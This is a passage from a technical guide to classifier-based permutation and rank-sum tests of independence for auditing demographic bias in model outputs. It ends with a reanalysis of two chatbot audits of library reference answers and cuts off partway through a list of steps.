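Shuffled pairs also work for several attributes at once. If the auditor keeps each person's sex, race and age together when shuffling, the test can detect dependence on any of them or on a combination. Wang and colleagues predicted sex and race separately, and they acknowledge that this cannot detect bias that appears only where the two intersect. To predict the combination directly, they would have needed a class for each of their 12 groups.

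Accuracy is a poor measure for direct prediction when the groups differ in size. If 90% of applicants are white, a classifier that always answers "white" is right 90% of the time without having learned anything. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023) instead uses the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random member of one group gets a higher score than a random member of the other, counting ties as half. Under independence, the AUC is one half whatever the group sizes. In the shuffled-pairs design, R is one minus the AUC if there are no ties.

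### Where classifier tests come from

Friedman's *On Multivariate Goodness–of–Fit and Two–Sample Testing* (2003) showed how to use a classifier to check whether two samples come from the same distribution. He labeled each observation by its sample, trained a classifier to predict the labels, and compared the two samples' scores with a standard test for one-dimensional data. He warned that the standard tables for such tests hold only if training and scoring use separate data. Otherwise, one has to shuffle the labels many times and retrain the classifier each time, which is valid but slow for a large model. *AUC optimization and the two-sample problem* (2009) built the split into the method, learning a scoring function on one half of the data and applying it to the other.

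In *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014) brought prediction of the protected attribute into fairness auditing. They predicted it from the other information about applicants, before any decision was made. They argued that if nobody can tell an applicant's group from that information, no decision based on it can have disparate impact. They defined disparate impact by the 80% rule from US employment guidance, under which a group's selection rate should be more than 80% of the majority's.

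Suppose a firm selects 40% of minority applicants and 50% of majority applicants, a ratio of 0.8. If we guess that everyone selected is in the majority and everyone else is in the minority, we are wrong about 40% of the minority and 50% of the majority. The average of these two error rates, called the balanced error rate, is 45%, compared with 50% for random guessing. In general, if the firm selects a share β of the minority and the ratio is 0.8, this guess has a balanced error rate of 1/2 − β/8.

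The connection between balanced error rate and disparate impact weakens when selection is rare. If a firm selects 1% of the minority and 2% of the majority, the ratio of selection rates is only 0.5, but guessing a person's group from the firm's decision still has a balanced error rate of 49.5%. Feldman and colleagues noted that their bound becomes uninformative as β, the minority's selection rate, approaches zero, and *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) proves that a balanced error rate of one half does not rule out disparate impact. Tests on outputs have the same limitation because classifiers respond to differences in probability, so they have trouble detecting a large ratio between two very small selection rates.

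In *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016) revived Friedman's idea with neural networks, using accuracy on held-out data as the test statistic. They also tested for independence by comparing real pairs with shuffled ones. In one experiment, the second variable was a cosine of the first plus noise, a dependence that ordinary correlation misses. A network with one hidden layer of 20 units needed fewer observations to detect it than the three other tests they tried. They cautioned that methods designed specifically for independence may have more power than general two-sample tests.

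### Choosing the split and the classifier

A larger training set produces a better classifier but leaves fewer people to test it on. Cai and colleagues found that an equal split worked very well in their simulations. Suppose an auditor with 4,000 people predicts sex directly and tests at the 5% level. If the auditor trains on half of the people and the classifier reaches 54% accuracy, Lopez-Paz and Oquab's approximate formula gives the test a power of about 97%. If the auditor trains on 90% of them and accuracy rises to 55%, power falls to about 64%, because only 400 people remain for the test.

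Wang and colleagues avoided this choice by using each run once as the test data. This tests every answer, but the five accuracies are not independent, because any two of the classifiers share three quarters of their training data. A t-test that treats the accuracies as independent, as theirs did, can therefore give a misleading p-value.

The best type of classifier depends on how the groups differ. Friedman expected decision trees to do well if the difference lies in a few features, and methods based on similar cases to do well if it is spread over many. The auditor doesn't have to guess which will work best, because it is legitimate to try as many classifiers and settings as time allows on the training half, for example by cross-validation, and keep the best. The auditor should then test only that one on the held-out half. Wang and colleagues tested all three of their classifiers on held-out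 data, so they had to apply a stricter significance threshold. They also left the classifiers' settings at standard values, which may be why a one-word rule could beat them.

Flexible classifiers also need regularization, meaning limits that make them less likely to memorize the training data. Cai and colleagues used a network with one hidden layer, an L1 penalty and dropout. The L1 penalty discourages large weights and pushes many of them to zero, so that most features have no effect on the output. Dropout switches off a random 10% to 30% of the hidden units during training, so that the network can't rely on any single one. Both methods help the classifier find a weak dependence among many irrelevant features, but the false alarm rate is correct even without them.

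### Turning texts into features

The auditor has to turn texts into numbers before a standard classifier can use them. The simplest way is to count words. Wang and colleagues used the 50 most frequent content words for each model and setting, giving more weight to words that appear in fewer answers. Word counts make it easy to see what the classifier found, as with "Dear", but they ignore word order, and two answers with similar words can differ in accuracy or usefulness.

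Vocabulary size can also change the result. *Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models in Academic Library Reference Services* (Wang, Bradley and colleagues, 2025), an earlier audit by the same lead author, used 120 words for Llama 3.1 8B. Logistic regression identified the sender's racial or ethnic group 18.6% of the time, significantly more than the 16.7% expected by chance. In the later audit, which used 50 words, the figure was 17.2%, which was not significant. The audits also differed in other ways, including how they sampled surnames, so vocabulary size may not be the only reason for the different results.

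The alternative to word counts is an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that a pretrained language model computes from a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Embeddings can reflect tone and content that word counts miss, but they make it harder to tell which difference the classifier has used.

Lopez-Paz and Oquab's work on telling real photographs from generated ones shows how much a classifier's features matter. Classifiers trained on raw pixels were almost always right, even when the generated pictures looked good, because the generator left a faint checkerboard pattern. When the researchers switched to features from a network pretrained on natural photographs, the test became a better guide to how realistic the pictures looked. In a fairness audit, a classifier could similarly pick up on a stray formatting difference between two batches of answers.

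The auditor may compute word weights or embeddings on the whole sample before splitting it, as long as this step uses only the outputs. Under independence, the outputs contain no information about the held-out people's attributes. Choosing the words that best separate men from women uses the attributes, so the auditor must do it on the training half alone.

### Removing names and other giveaways

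A chatbot that begins its answer with "Dear Maria" reveals the user's probable sex in its output. A classifier can learn to use such names to tell real pairs from shuffled ones, and the test will reject independence. That rejection is correct, but it doesn't show whether Maria and Mark get different help, which is what the auditor wanted to know.

The remedy is to replace every name with the same placeholder and to remove gendered titles such as "Mr." and "Ms." Both library audits removed these titles. Deleting whole greetings would remove too much, because it would have hidden the only sex difference that Wang and colleagues found in 2026. Auditors also have to decide which pronouns to remove. An answer that calls the user's unnamed doctor "he" may be worth detecting, while one that calls the user "she" may only repeat what the user wrote.

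Outputs can also state the attribute in other words. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) addresses this problem in messages written by users. Software that recognizes names and places misses phrases such as "As a single mother", so the study used a language model to label every message that directly stated an age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, then removed those messages. An auditor could screen outputs the same way, but should mask the phrase instead of dropping the whole output. If the model mentions the attribute more often for one group, dropping those outputs would remove more of that group from the sample.

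Masking tools also make mistakes. If a tool recognizes common English names more reliably than others, the names it leaves in the text will identify the groups it handles badly. In an audit with constructed queries, the auditor knows which name went into each request and can search for that exact name.

A control run can show whether something other than the attribute reveals the groups. *Agreement Is Not Fidelity* (2026) examined comments on images that a model wrote in the role of different viewers, and a word-based classifier could recover the viewers' attributes from the comments. Since different viewers may have seen somewhat different images, the study also had the model comment on the images without a role. On those comments, the classifier scored between 0.50 and 0.51, close to chance, so the content of the images did not explain its earlier success. An auditor of a chatbot can likewise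 resend each request without a name and check whether the classifier still beats chance.

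## Turning classifier scores into a p-value

The auditor can get a p-value from the held-out classifier scores in two ways. The first, used by Cai and colleagues, is to compare the rank-sum statistic R with a normal distribution that is the same for every audit, which takes a single calculation. The second is to shuffle the attributes many times and count how often the shuffled data look as extreme as the real data. Shuffling takes longer but needs fewer assumptions, and fairness audits often violate the first method's assumptions.

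### The rank-sum statistic and its variance

A held-out half of n2 people gives n2 real pairs and n2 shuffled pairs, so there are n2² ways to compare one of each. In symbols, the share in which the real pair has the lower score is:

R = (1/n2²) Σᵢ Σⱼ 1{s(Oᵢ, Aᵢ) < s(Oⱼ, Aⱼ₊₁)}

Here s is the classifier score, Aⱼ₊₁ is the attribute of the next person on the list, and 1{…} equals 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 if not.

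The six-person example had three people in its held-out half. Suppose the classifier gives their real pairs (64, man), (49, woman) and (77, woman) scores of 0.55, 0.58 and 0.44. It gives the shuffled pairs (64, woman), (49, woman) and (77, man) scores of 0.48, 0.58 and 0.61. Compared with the three shuffled pairs, the first real pair scores lower than two, the second lower than one and the third lower than all three, so R is 6/9, or 0.67. The classifier did worse than chance, but three people are too few to conclude much from that.

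With more people, the auditor needs to know how much R varies by chance. A pair's position is the share of all possible shuffled pairs that score no higher than it does. If outputs and attribute are independent, positions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so each has variance 1/12. R − 1/2 is approximately the average position of the shuffled pairs minus the average position of the real pairs. Each average has variance (1/12)/n2, so if the two averages were unrelated, R would have variance of about (1/6)/n2.

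The averages are related, however, because each shuffled pair shares its output with one real pair and its attribute with another. Cai and colleagues therefore subtract two corrections:

σ̂² = 1/6 − 2C_O − 2C_A

To get C_O, the auditor matches each real pair with the shuffled pair that has the same output, subtracts each pair's position from one half, multiplies the two differences, and averages the products. C_A is the same average for real and shuffled pairs that share an attribute. The p-value is Φ(√n2 (R − 1/2)/σ̂), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

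For example, if n2 = 1,000 and the corrections are about zero, the standard error of R is √(1/6)/√1,000, or 0.0129. An R of 0.47 is then 0.03/0.0129 = 2.3 standard errors below one half, which gives a p-value of about 0.01.

The corrections can change the p-value substantially. Any position can be written as 1/2 + g(O) + h(A) + k(O, A), where g depends only on the output, h depends only on the attribute, and k is their interaction. The real and shuffled lists contain the same outputs and the same attributes, so g and h cancel when we subtract one average from the other. Only k remains, and under independence the true value of σ² is twice the variance of k. σ² is never more than 1/6. If 90% of the variation in positions comes from the output alone and the rest from the interaction, σ² is 1/60. With 1,000 people, an R of 0.49 then has a p-value of 0.007, whereas using 1/6 would give 0.22.

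### What the theorem requires

Cai and colleagues prove that √n2 (R − 1/2)/σ̂ approaches a standard normal distribution under independence if three conditions hold:

- The people in the held-out half are independent draws from one population.
- The classifier scores are continuous, so that ties have probability zero.
- The variance σ² does not vanish too fast. It may shrink as the sample grows, but n2^(1/3) × σ² must grow without limit.

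In simulations with 1,000 observations, the test had the correct false alarm rate. But every simulated variable was continuous, whereas sex and race have a few categories and many model outputs are decisions or ratings.

Repeated outputs for one person or name violate the condition of independent draws. Shuffling whole clusters, as described earlier, fixes this. The other two conditions can fail even when every row is a different person.

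### Ties between scores

If outputs are yes/no decisions and the attribute has two groups, there are only four possible pairs, so the classifier gives at most four different scores. Suppose a model approves half of each of two equal groups, and the classifier gives each of the four pairs a different score. A real and a shuffled pair then tie in a quarter of the comparisons. R counts a tie as zero, so it is about 0.375 instead of 0.5. With 1,000 people and a variance of 1/6, that is nearly ten standard errors below 0.5, and the auditor would reject independence even though it holds.

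The number of ties also depends on the data. Kuchibhotla points out that the ranks of 100 yes/no draws depend on how common "yes" is, so a test based on those ranks is no longer distribution-free.

Cai and colleagues recommend breaking ties at random. The auditor draws a random number between 0 and 1 for every pair, and when two scores are equal, the pair with the smaller number counts as lower. Kuchibhotla gets the same effect by adding tiny random noise to every score. In the example, this brings R back to about 0.5. The auditor must calculate σ̂² from the positions after tie-breaking. The auditor should also fix the random seed in advance, because another seed gives a slightly different p-value.

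Ties have little effect on R when every output is a different long text. With two equal groups, about half of the shuffled pairs are identical to the real pair with the same output. For 1,000 people, this produces about 500 ties in a million comparisons, which changes R by about 0.00025.

### When the classifier ignores the attribute

The third condition fails if the trained classifier ignores the attribute. Its score is then a function of the output alone, so a person's real and shuffled pairs get the same score. The list of real scores is therefore identical to the list of shuffled scores, whatever the data. If all n2 outputs have different scores, exactly n2(n2 − 1)/2 of the n2² comparisons have the real pair lower, which gives

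R = 1/2 − 1/(2n2)

For 1,000 people R is always 0.4995. It doesn't vary at all, so its true variance is zero.

The estimate σ̂² should then also be zero, but it equals 1/6 − 2C_O − 2C_A, where C_O and C_A are averages that contain noise. The positions are 1/n2, 2/n2 and so on up to 1, and pairs that share an output have the same position. Averaging (1/2 − position)² over these values gives C_O = 1/12 + 1/(6n2²), so 1/6 − 2C_O is −1/(3n2²), which is practically zero. The remaining term, −2C_A, compares neighbors in a randomly ordered list, so it is as likely to be positive as negative, and for 1,000 people its standard deviation is about 0.005. The variance estimate is therefore negative about half the time, and the p-value is then undefined.

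The way software handles a negative variance estimate can create false alarms. If a program replaces the estimate with a small positive number such as 0.000001, an R of 0.4995 is 16 standard errors below one half. A similar failure occurs when a classifier gives every pair the same score. Without tie-breaking, R is then 0, which is 39 standard errors below one half if the variance is set to 1/6.

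This collapse is most likely when the audited model is fair. If outputs are independent of the attribute, the attribute can't help the classifier, and a penalty on large weights tends to remove it. Cai and colleagues state that common classifiers, including neural networks, easily meet their condition, but they also recommend a kind of penalty that can violate it. Random forests, which are ensembles of decision trees, carry a related risk because each split considers only a random subset of columns. If a text embedding has 768 numbers and the attribute is one more column, a forest that considers 28 columns at each split will consider the attribute at fewer than 4% of splits.

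The estimate σ̂² is also unreliable when the classifier uses the attribute only slightly, because noise in the estimate can exceed the true variance σ². With 1,000 held-out people, an estimate below about 0.02 is too close to zero to rely on. For continuous scores, the auditor can replace the estimate with 1/6. Under independence, σ² is never larger than 1/6, so this lowers the test's power but does not add false alarms in large samples.

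The auditor can also prevent the collapse by making the real and shuffled pairs from different people, as *On Ranking-based Tests of Independence* (Limnios and Clémençon, 2024) proposes. The two lists are then independent, so tables for the ordinary rank-sum test give an exact p-value at any sample size, if the auditor handles ties. However, this method leaves fewer pairs. With 500 real and 500 shuffled pairs from 1,000 people, the standard error of R is 0.0183, and an R of 0.47 has a p-value of 0.05 instead of 0.01.

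Limnios and Clémençon used their test to check statistical parity in a synthetic dataset modeled on real bank-account fraud. They could not reject independence between predicted fraud risk and three attributes, including age. But they drew only 1,000 records and used some of them for training, so the result rules out only fairly strong dependence.

### Shuffling with the classifier held fixed

The permutation test uses the same trained classifier but gets its p-value from the held-out data:

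1. Train the classifier on the training half and do not change it afterwards.
2. Calculate a test statistic on the held-out half, such as R or the average score of the real pairs.
3. Shuffle the attributes among the held-out people and calculate the same statistic again.
4. Repeat step 3 until there are B shuffles, and count the number b whose statistic is at least as extreme as the real one.
5. Calculate p = (1 + b)/(1 + B).

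With B = 199 and b = 4, the p-value is 5/200, or 0.025.

Like the test with eight applicants, this one is valid at every sample size. Under independence, the real assignment of attributes to people is one more random assignment, so the real statistic and the 199 shuffled ones are exchangeable. The real statistic is therefore equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 200. The auditor rejects at the 5% level only if it is among the 10 most extreme, which has probability 10/200. Counting ties in b can only raise the p-value, so the test remains valid when some statistics are equal. As before, the classifier must not have seen the held-out attributes.

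This method also works when the classifier ignores the attribute. Shuffling then leaves every score unchanged, so all the statistics are equal, b equals B, and the p-value is 1. The auditor avoids a false alarm but learns nothing about the model.

Leaving out the 1 in the numerator and denominator would break the guarantee. With B = 100, an auditor who uses b/B at the 5% level rejects whenever b is 5 or less, which happens with probability 6/101, or 5.9%, under the null hypothesis. The auditor may also report a p-value of zero, which 100 shuffles cannot justify.

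Cha, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *More Permutations Do Not Always Increase Power*, show that round numbers of shuffles are a poor choice. Let b be the number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real data. At the 5% level, both 199 and 200 shuffles lead to rejection only if b is 9 or less, but the extra shuffle can increase b and so make rejection less likely. With B shuffles, power is at a local maximum when (B + 1) times the significance level is a whole number, as with 199 or 999 shuffles. The loss from one extra shuffle is small, at most 0.65 percentage points by their formula when going from 199 to 200.

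A more important reason to use many shuffles is that the estimated p-value depends on which random shuffles the auditor draws. If the p-value from all possible shuffles is 0.05, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.015 with 199 shuffles and about 0.002 with 9,999. The auditor has to fix the number of shuffles, B, in advance, because stopping as soon as the result looks significant requires the methods for repeated looks in a later section.

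Thousands of shuffles can be quick, because the classifier only has to score each possible pair once. With 1,000 people and two groups, there are 2,000 possible pairs, and each shuffle looks up 1,000 of those scores. Some other independence statistics compare every observation with every other, which makes each shuffle slow. For these, *Cheap Permutation Testing* (Domingo-Enrich, Dwivedi and Mackey, 2025) puts observations into bins and permutes the bins. The false alarm rate stays exact, and the paper proves that power remains close to that of the full test.

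The permutation test can also be more powerful than the Gaussian test. Shuffling already produces unrelated pairs for comparison, so the auditor can drop the shifted pairs from the held-out half and use only the average position of the real pairs in a ranking of all possible pairs. This halves the variance. With 1,000 people and no corrections, a true difference of 0.03 in average position is 2.3 standard errors for R but 3.3 for the new statistic. The result also no longer depends on the order of the list, which determines the shifted pairs in R.

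### Retraining on every shuffle

Instead of splitting the sample, Friedman shuffles all of it and trains a new classifier each time. *The Classification Permutation Test* (2016) uses this approach, with accuracy on people outside the training set as one of its statistics. The same p-value formula applies and remains exact because the real data and every shuffled dataset go through the same procedure.

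Even a badly biased measure of accuracy is acceptable. *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection* (2016) explains that the test is unaffected if every shuffle introduces the same bias. An auditor may even use accuracy on the training data, although this can leave the test without power. The memorizing classifier in the earlier example of chatbot texts is right about 75% of the time on its training data whether the attributes are real or shuffled, so the test cannot detect dependence. Accuracy from cross-validation is usually a better choice. To compute it, the auditor divides the sample into parts called folds and, for each fold, trains a classifier on the others and tests it on that fold.

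Retraining lets everyone contribute to both training and testing, which helps when the sample is small, but it takes more computing time. Cai and colleagues needed about 14 minutes to run their test once on 11,188 cells with more than 170,000 measurements each. Training that network 200 times would take about 46 hours, whereas holding it fixed would take only one training run.

*Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2021) compares the same two options, permuting all the data or only the testing part, for a related test that uses one part of the data to determine weights and another for testing. Both options are valid in finite samples. Permuting only the testing part avoids recalculating the weights and makes the test's power easier to analyze.

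### Permutation tests of a single fairness metric

The guarantee for permutation tests applies to the hypothesis that outputs and the protected attribute are independent. Auditors often want to test a narrower hypothesis, such as that two groups have the same false negative rate (the share of people with a positive true outcome whom the model rejects). *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* (DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2020) shows that an ordinary permutation test can raise too many false alarms about such a metric when the groups differ in other ways.

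One simulation study used two groups of 200 people, with positive outcomes for 80% of group A and 20% of group B. The classifier was right 90% of the time in both groups, so both false negative rates were 10%. The permutation test still found a significant difference between these rates at the 5% level in 12.2% of 10,000 simulations.

This happens because shuffling changes how many positive cases each group has. The real groups have about 160 and 40, so the difference between their false negative rates has variance 0.09/160 + 0.09/40, or a standard deviation of 0.053. After shuffling, each group has about 100 positive cases, and the standard deviation falls to 0.042. Differences that are ordinary for the real groups therefore look extreme among the shuffled ones. The normal approximation predicts false alarms in about 12% of tests, close to what DiCiccio and colleagues found.

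They solve this by studentizing the statistic, which means dividing it by an estimate of its standard error. The auditor does this for the real data and again for every shuffle, so the real difference is divided by about 0.053 and the shuffled differences by about 0.042. In large samples, both then have standard deviation 1, so the comparison is fair. In the simulation, this lowered the false alarm rate to 4.9%. When no formula for the standard error exists, the auditor can estimate it by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new samples from the data with replacement. Bootstrapping the difference without studentizing it gave a much higher false alarm rate of 10.8%.

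For this metric, the auditor could also shuffle group labels only among people with positive outcomes. The groups would keep their 160 and 40 positive cases, and the test would be exact if, among those people, the model's inputs had the same distribution in both groups.

The error can be much larger. DiCiccio and colleagues also examined FairTest, a software package whose permutation test measures the correlation between a protected attribute and a model's errors. They simulated errors that were uncorrelated with the attribute but varied far more at some of its values than at others. At the 5% level, FairTest's test rejected zero correlation in 75.1% of simulations, compared with 4.3% for the studentized version.

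The two bell curves from the beginning, which have the same mean but standard deviations of 6 and 14, show how this affects the interpretation of an audit. Suppose the sample has 900 people from the narrow-curve group and 100 from the wide-curve group. A permutation test of the difference in means at the 5% level will then reject about 29% of the time. Rejecting independence is correct, because the two distributions differ, but an auditor would be wrong to report that one group scores higher on average. If the group sizes are reversed, the same test almost never rejects.

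Auditors need to studentize the test statistic if they name a metric or say which group is worse off, but not if they claim only that outputs depend on the attribute.

### Accuracy, ranks and ROC curves

The permutation test works with any statistic, so the choice of statistic affects only power and interpretation. Accuracy is the most familiar, but it uses only whether a score is above or below one half. If real pairs score around 0.62 and shuffled pairs around 0.60, the classifier labels every pair as real and is right 50% of the time. R can still detect the difference because the real pairs tend to rank higher.

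Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman (2016), in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing*, studied tests based on classifier accuracy in a simple case where two groups follow normal distributions that differ only in their means. As the number of features grows, the sample size needed to test a linear classifier's held-out accuracy grows at the same rate as for the best possible test, but is larger by a constant factor. Part of the difference comes from reducing each score to a yes/no guess. When an auditor predicts the attribute directly and the scores of two equally sized groups follow normal distributions that differ only by a small shift in mean, a test of accuracy needs about 50% more people than a rank-sum test for the same power.

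The average score and the average log odds, log[s/(1 − s)], use more information than accuracy but are more sensitive to extreme scores. One pair with a score of 0.999 counts as much in the average log odds as 34 pairs with scores of 0.55. Cai and colleagues prefer ranks because of this sensitivity and because the normal approximation for the other statistics needs additional assumptions about the scores. With a permutation test, extreme scores can reduce power but do not make false alarms more likely.

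A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the share of real pairs a classifier accepts at each rate of wrongly accepting shuffled ones. The rank-sum test uses the area under the whole curve. Limnios and Clémençon also tried statistics that count only the highest-ranked 5%, 10% or 15% of pairs, which could suit an audit where a model treats most people alike but gives a few members of one group a very unusual answer. In their experiments, these statistics had less power in small samples, because they used fewer observations, and missed weak dependence spread over many features. The rank-sum test is therefore the safer default.

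### Why a t-test over folds is unreliable

Many audits, like that of Wang and colleagues, use a t-test to compare the average accuracy over several folds with chance. This wrongly treats the folds' accuracies as independent. The t-test estimates uncertainty from the differences between those accuracies, and those differences can be misleadingly small.

For example, a classifier might guess that a person has the same sex as whoever in the training data received the most similar answer. Suppose the answers given to Maria in fold 1 and Anna in fold 2 are each other's closest match. Each woman's sex then determines the guess for the other, so the two guesses are either both right or both wrong. Many such pairs make the accuracies of the folds rise and fall together, so the differences between folds understate how much the average accuracy would vary across new samples.

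*Time for a change* (2016), a tutorial on comparing classifiers, cites a 1998 study by Dietterich in which this kind of t-test had a false alarm rate far above its nominal level. It also cites a proof by Nadeau and Bengio that the correlation between folds has no unbiased estimator, so the auditor can't simply measure the correlation and subtract its effect.

Using more folds does not help much, because the folds contain the same people. *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (2026) reports a simulation with 250 observations in which the variance of a cross-validated estimate differed by less than 3% between 5 folds, 10 folds and one fold per observation.

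Nadeau and Bengio proposed an approximate correction for repeated random splits, described in *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error* (2020). The correction replaces the factor 1/J in the variance of the average, where J is the number of repetitions, with 1/J plus the ratio of test-set size to training-set size. Applied to five folds, it changes the factor from 1/5 to 1/5 + 1/4, which makes the standard error 1.5 times as large. A t-value of 3.0 then falls to 2.0, and the two-sided p-value rises from 0.04 to 0.12.

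This problem probably doesn't explain the sex difference that Wang and colleagues found in Llama's answers. They tested 2,500 answers in that setting, so the standard error would be one percentage point if the guesses were independent. An accuracy of 55.8% is nearly six standard errors above chance, and about four even if the true variance is twice as large. The choice of test matters more for results close to the significance threshold, such as the neural network's 51.9%.

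A better option for an auditor who wants to use every person for testing is to rerun the whole cross-validation on each shuffle. Another is to use a normal approximation for a rank-sum statistic that combines several folds, which Chen and Lei (2026) derive in *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference*. They use it to check whether a model's predicted probabilities match reality. The approximation requires a stable classifier, roughly one that barely changes when a single training example changes, which is hard to verify for a large neural network.

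A simpler option is to train on one half and test on the other, then swap the halves. This gives two p-values that are not independent, but twice the smaller one is still a valid p-value, and so is twice their average. If they are 0.01 and 0.20, these rules give 0.02 and 0.21, so the auditor has to choose the rule before seeing the results.

### Choosing a route

For most audits, the best default is to hold the classifier fixed and shuffle the held-out attributes. The resulting test is exact in finite samples, handles ties and classifiers that ignore the attribute, and usually adds little computing time.

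| Situation | Route |
|---|---|
| Most audits, including those of decisions, ratings and texts | Hold the classifier fixed and shuffle the held-out attributes at least 999 times |
| Many tests with very small significance thresholds, nearly all scores distinct, and σ̂² well above zero | Gaussian p-value |
| A few hundred people and a classifier that trains in seconds | Retrain on every shuffle |
| A claim about one metric or about which group is worse off | Permutation test with a studentized statistic |

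The Gaussian formula is most useful when an auditor runs many tests. With 100 tests and a threshold of 0.0005 for each, a permutation test needs at least 1,999 shuffles before it can reject, while the Gaussian formula can give arbitrarily small p-values without extra computation. Before relying on the formula, the auditor should check the number of ties and the value of σ̂², and confirm a few results by shuffling.

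The auditor should write down the method for computing the p-value, the statistic, the number of shuffles and the random seed before scoring the held-out half. Running several versions and reporting the smallest p-value would raise the false alarm rate, even if each version is valid by itself. If the Gaussian and permutation p-values for the same statistic clearly disagree, the auditor should trust the permutation result, because it does not depend on the variance estimate.

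## A worked audit of chatbot answers

Two library audits by Wang and colleagues show these choices in practice. The 2025 audit covered six models answering emails to academic libraries: Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B, Gemma 2 9B, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 2026 audit covered only the first three, which a library can run on its own computers, and added public libraries. Newer models have since replaced all six, so the audits are more useful as examples of method than as evidence about current chatbots.

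### How the 2026 audit worked

Each email asked one of three common questions. Academic libraries received questions about a special collection, the origin of a sports team's name, or a city's population in 1963 and 1993. Public libraries received requests for help signing and returning a form, uploading a résumé, or recovering an email password. Each email ended with the sender's name and a randomly chosen role, such as faculty member or undergraduate.

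The researchers drew first names from US baby-name records and surnames from the census, then drew a race label from the census figures for each surname. For example, the census records 95.2% of people named Wang as Asian and 2.6% as white, so a sender named Wang could occasionally be labelled white. They repeated the draws until each run of 500 emails had 41 or 42 senders from each of the 12 combinations of sex and race.

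Five runs gave 2,500 answers for each model and setting. Three classifiers (logistic regression, a neural network and the decision-tree ensemble XGBoost) predicted the sender's sex or race from the 50 most frequent content words, with each run serving once as the test data. A t-test compared the five accuracies with chance (50% for sex and 16.7% for race).

Three models and three classifiers gave nine tests for each setting and attribute, so the significance threshold was 0.05/9, or 0.0056. This corrects only for the nine tests of one attribute in one setting. Across all 36 tests, the chance of at least one false alarm could be as high as 20%, even if every t-test worked as intended.

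### One greeting and no significant race result

Only two of the 36 tests were significant, both for predicting sex from Llama's answers to academic emails. XGBoost scored 5.76 percentage points above chance and logistic regression scored 3.64 points above. None of the 18 race tests was significant.

To find the words responsible, Wang and colleagues fitted a second logistic regression to all 2,500 of Llama's academic answers. Only "dear" met their criteria. The gap mentioned earlier, between 66.1% of answers to women and 48.4% of answers to men, is about nine standard errors, so it is almost certainly real.

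In the 2025 audit, the greeting rates imply that the word "dear" roughly doubles the odds that the recipient is female. Wang and colleagues instead interpreted the word's coefficient as meaning that it made a female recipient roughly 2,700 times more likely. The coefficient describes an increase of one full unit in the word's weight, and a single "Dear" in a 200-word answer adds much less. If its weight were about 0.1, the two figures would agree.

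The 2026 audit also probably does not independently confirm the 2025 result, because the two papers most likely analyze the same answers. For the three models that appear in both, the average lengths of the academic answers are identical to the word, and the greeting rates are nearly identical (66.2% and 48.4% in 2025). The papers do, however, describe the surname sampling and one of the questions differently. If the answers are the same, reducing the vocabulary from 120 words to 50 raised XGBoost's margin for sex from 2.32 to 5.76 points and lowered logistic regression's from 5.00 to 3.64.

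### Recalculating the race result

The largest race margin in the 2026 audit was 3.09 points, for XGBoost on Ministral's answers to public library emails. Wang and colleagues did not treat it as evidence of a difference. They did not make the following calculation, which uses only their published accuracies.

If the 2,500 guesses were independent and no better than chance, the number of correct ones would follow a binomial distribution. The standard error of the accuracy would be √(1/6 × 5/6 / 2,500), or 0.75 points, for race and √(1/2 × 1/2 / 2,500), or 1 point, for sex. From Ministral's answers, XGBoost guessed the race label correctly for 494 senders, when chance would give about 417. This margin of 3.09 points is 4.1 standard errors.

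The table compares this measure with the outcome of the t-test for six results from the two audits. The roles are the ones stated at the end of each email, and the 2025 audit also included an attempt to predict them.

| Audit, model and setting | Predicted | Classifier | Points above chance | Binomial standard errors | t-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, Llama, academic | sex | XGBoost | 5.76 | 5.8 | significant |
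| 2026, Llama, academic | sex | logistic regression | 3.64 | 3.6 | significant |
| 2026, Ministral, public | race | XGBoost | 3.09 | 4.1 | not significant |
| 2025, Llama, academic | race | logistic regression | 1.93 | 2.6 | significant |
| 2025, Claude, academic | race | XGBoost | 2.33 | 3.1 | not significant |
| 2025, Ministral, academic | role | neural network | 4.61 | 6.2 | not significant |

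The last row almost certainly shows a missed difference. Ministral received the sender's role in plain text, and both other classifiers detected that its answers varied with the role. Yet the t-test rejected chance for a race margin of 1.93 points but not for a role margin of 4.61 points, even though both tasks had six classes and 2,500 answers.

The reason is that a t-test on five accuracies has to estimate the standard error from only five numbers. Even if the accuracies were independent, the estimate would fall between 0.42 and 1.54 times the true value in nine cases out of ten. Because of this uncertainty, t has to be about 5.4 to reach a p-value of 0.0056 with five accuracies, whereas a normal approximation with a known standard error requires only 2.8.

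If Ministral's five accuracies varied as much as the binomial distribution predicts, the t-value would be 4.1 and the p-value 0.014, which is not significant. If a model's answers really allowed a margin of 3.09 points, the t-test would give a significant result in only about 30% of audits of this size, compared with about 90% for a binomial test at the same threshold.

Results that do pass often pass because the accuracies happened to vary little. Llama's 3.64 points for sex could be significant only because the five accuracies were closer together than the binomial distribution predicts. The same is true of Llama's race result in 2025, for which the published confidence interval implies a standard error of 0.36 points, half the binomial figure. If that is an ordinary t-interval, the p-value is about 0.006, which is still above the 2025 audit's own threshold of 0.0028.

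The binomial figure is only approximate, though, because the five classifiers share most of their training data. If the true variance were twice the binomial variance, Ministral's margin would be 2.9 standard errors above chance, with a p-value of about 0.003. That would still be below the threshold of 0.0056, but it would not be significant after correcting for all 36 tests.

The rest of the 2026 results suggest that the binomial figure is not far off. Apart from the three margins for sex in Llama's academic answers and the three for race in Ministral's public answers, the root mean square distance from chance is about 0.9 standard errors, and none of the 30 remaining margins is more than two standard errors away. If the overlap in training data had greatly increased the variance, these margins would be more scattered. They are not 30 independent checks, though, because three classifiers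 were run on each set of answers.

A permutation test with retraining would settle the question:

1. Keep Ministral's 2,500 public answers and their division into five runs.
2. Shuffle the race labels among senders of the same sex in the same run, so that every group keeps its size.
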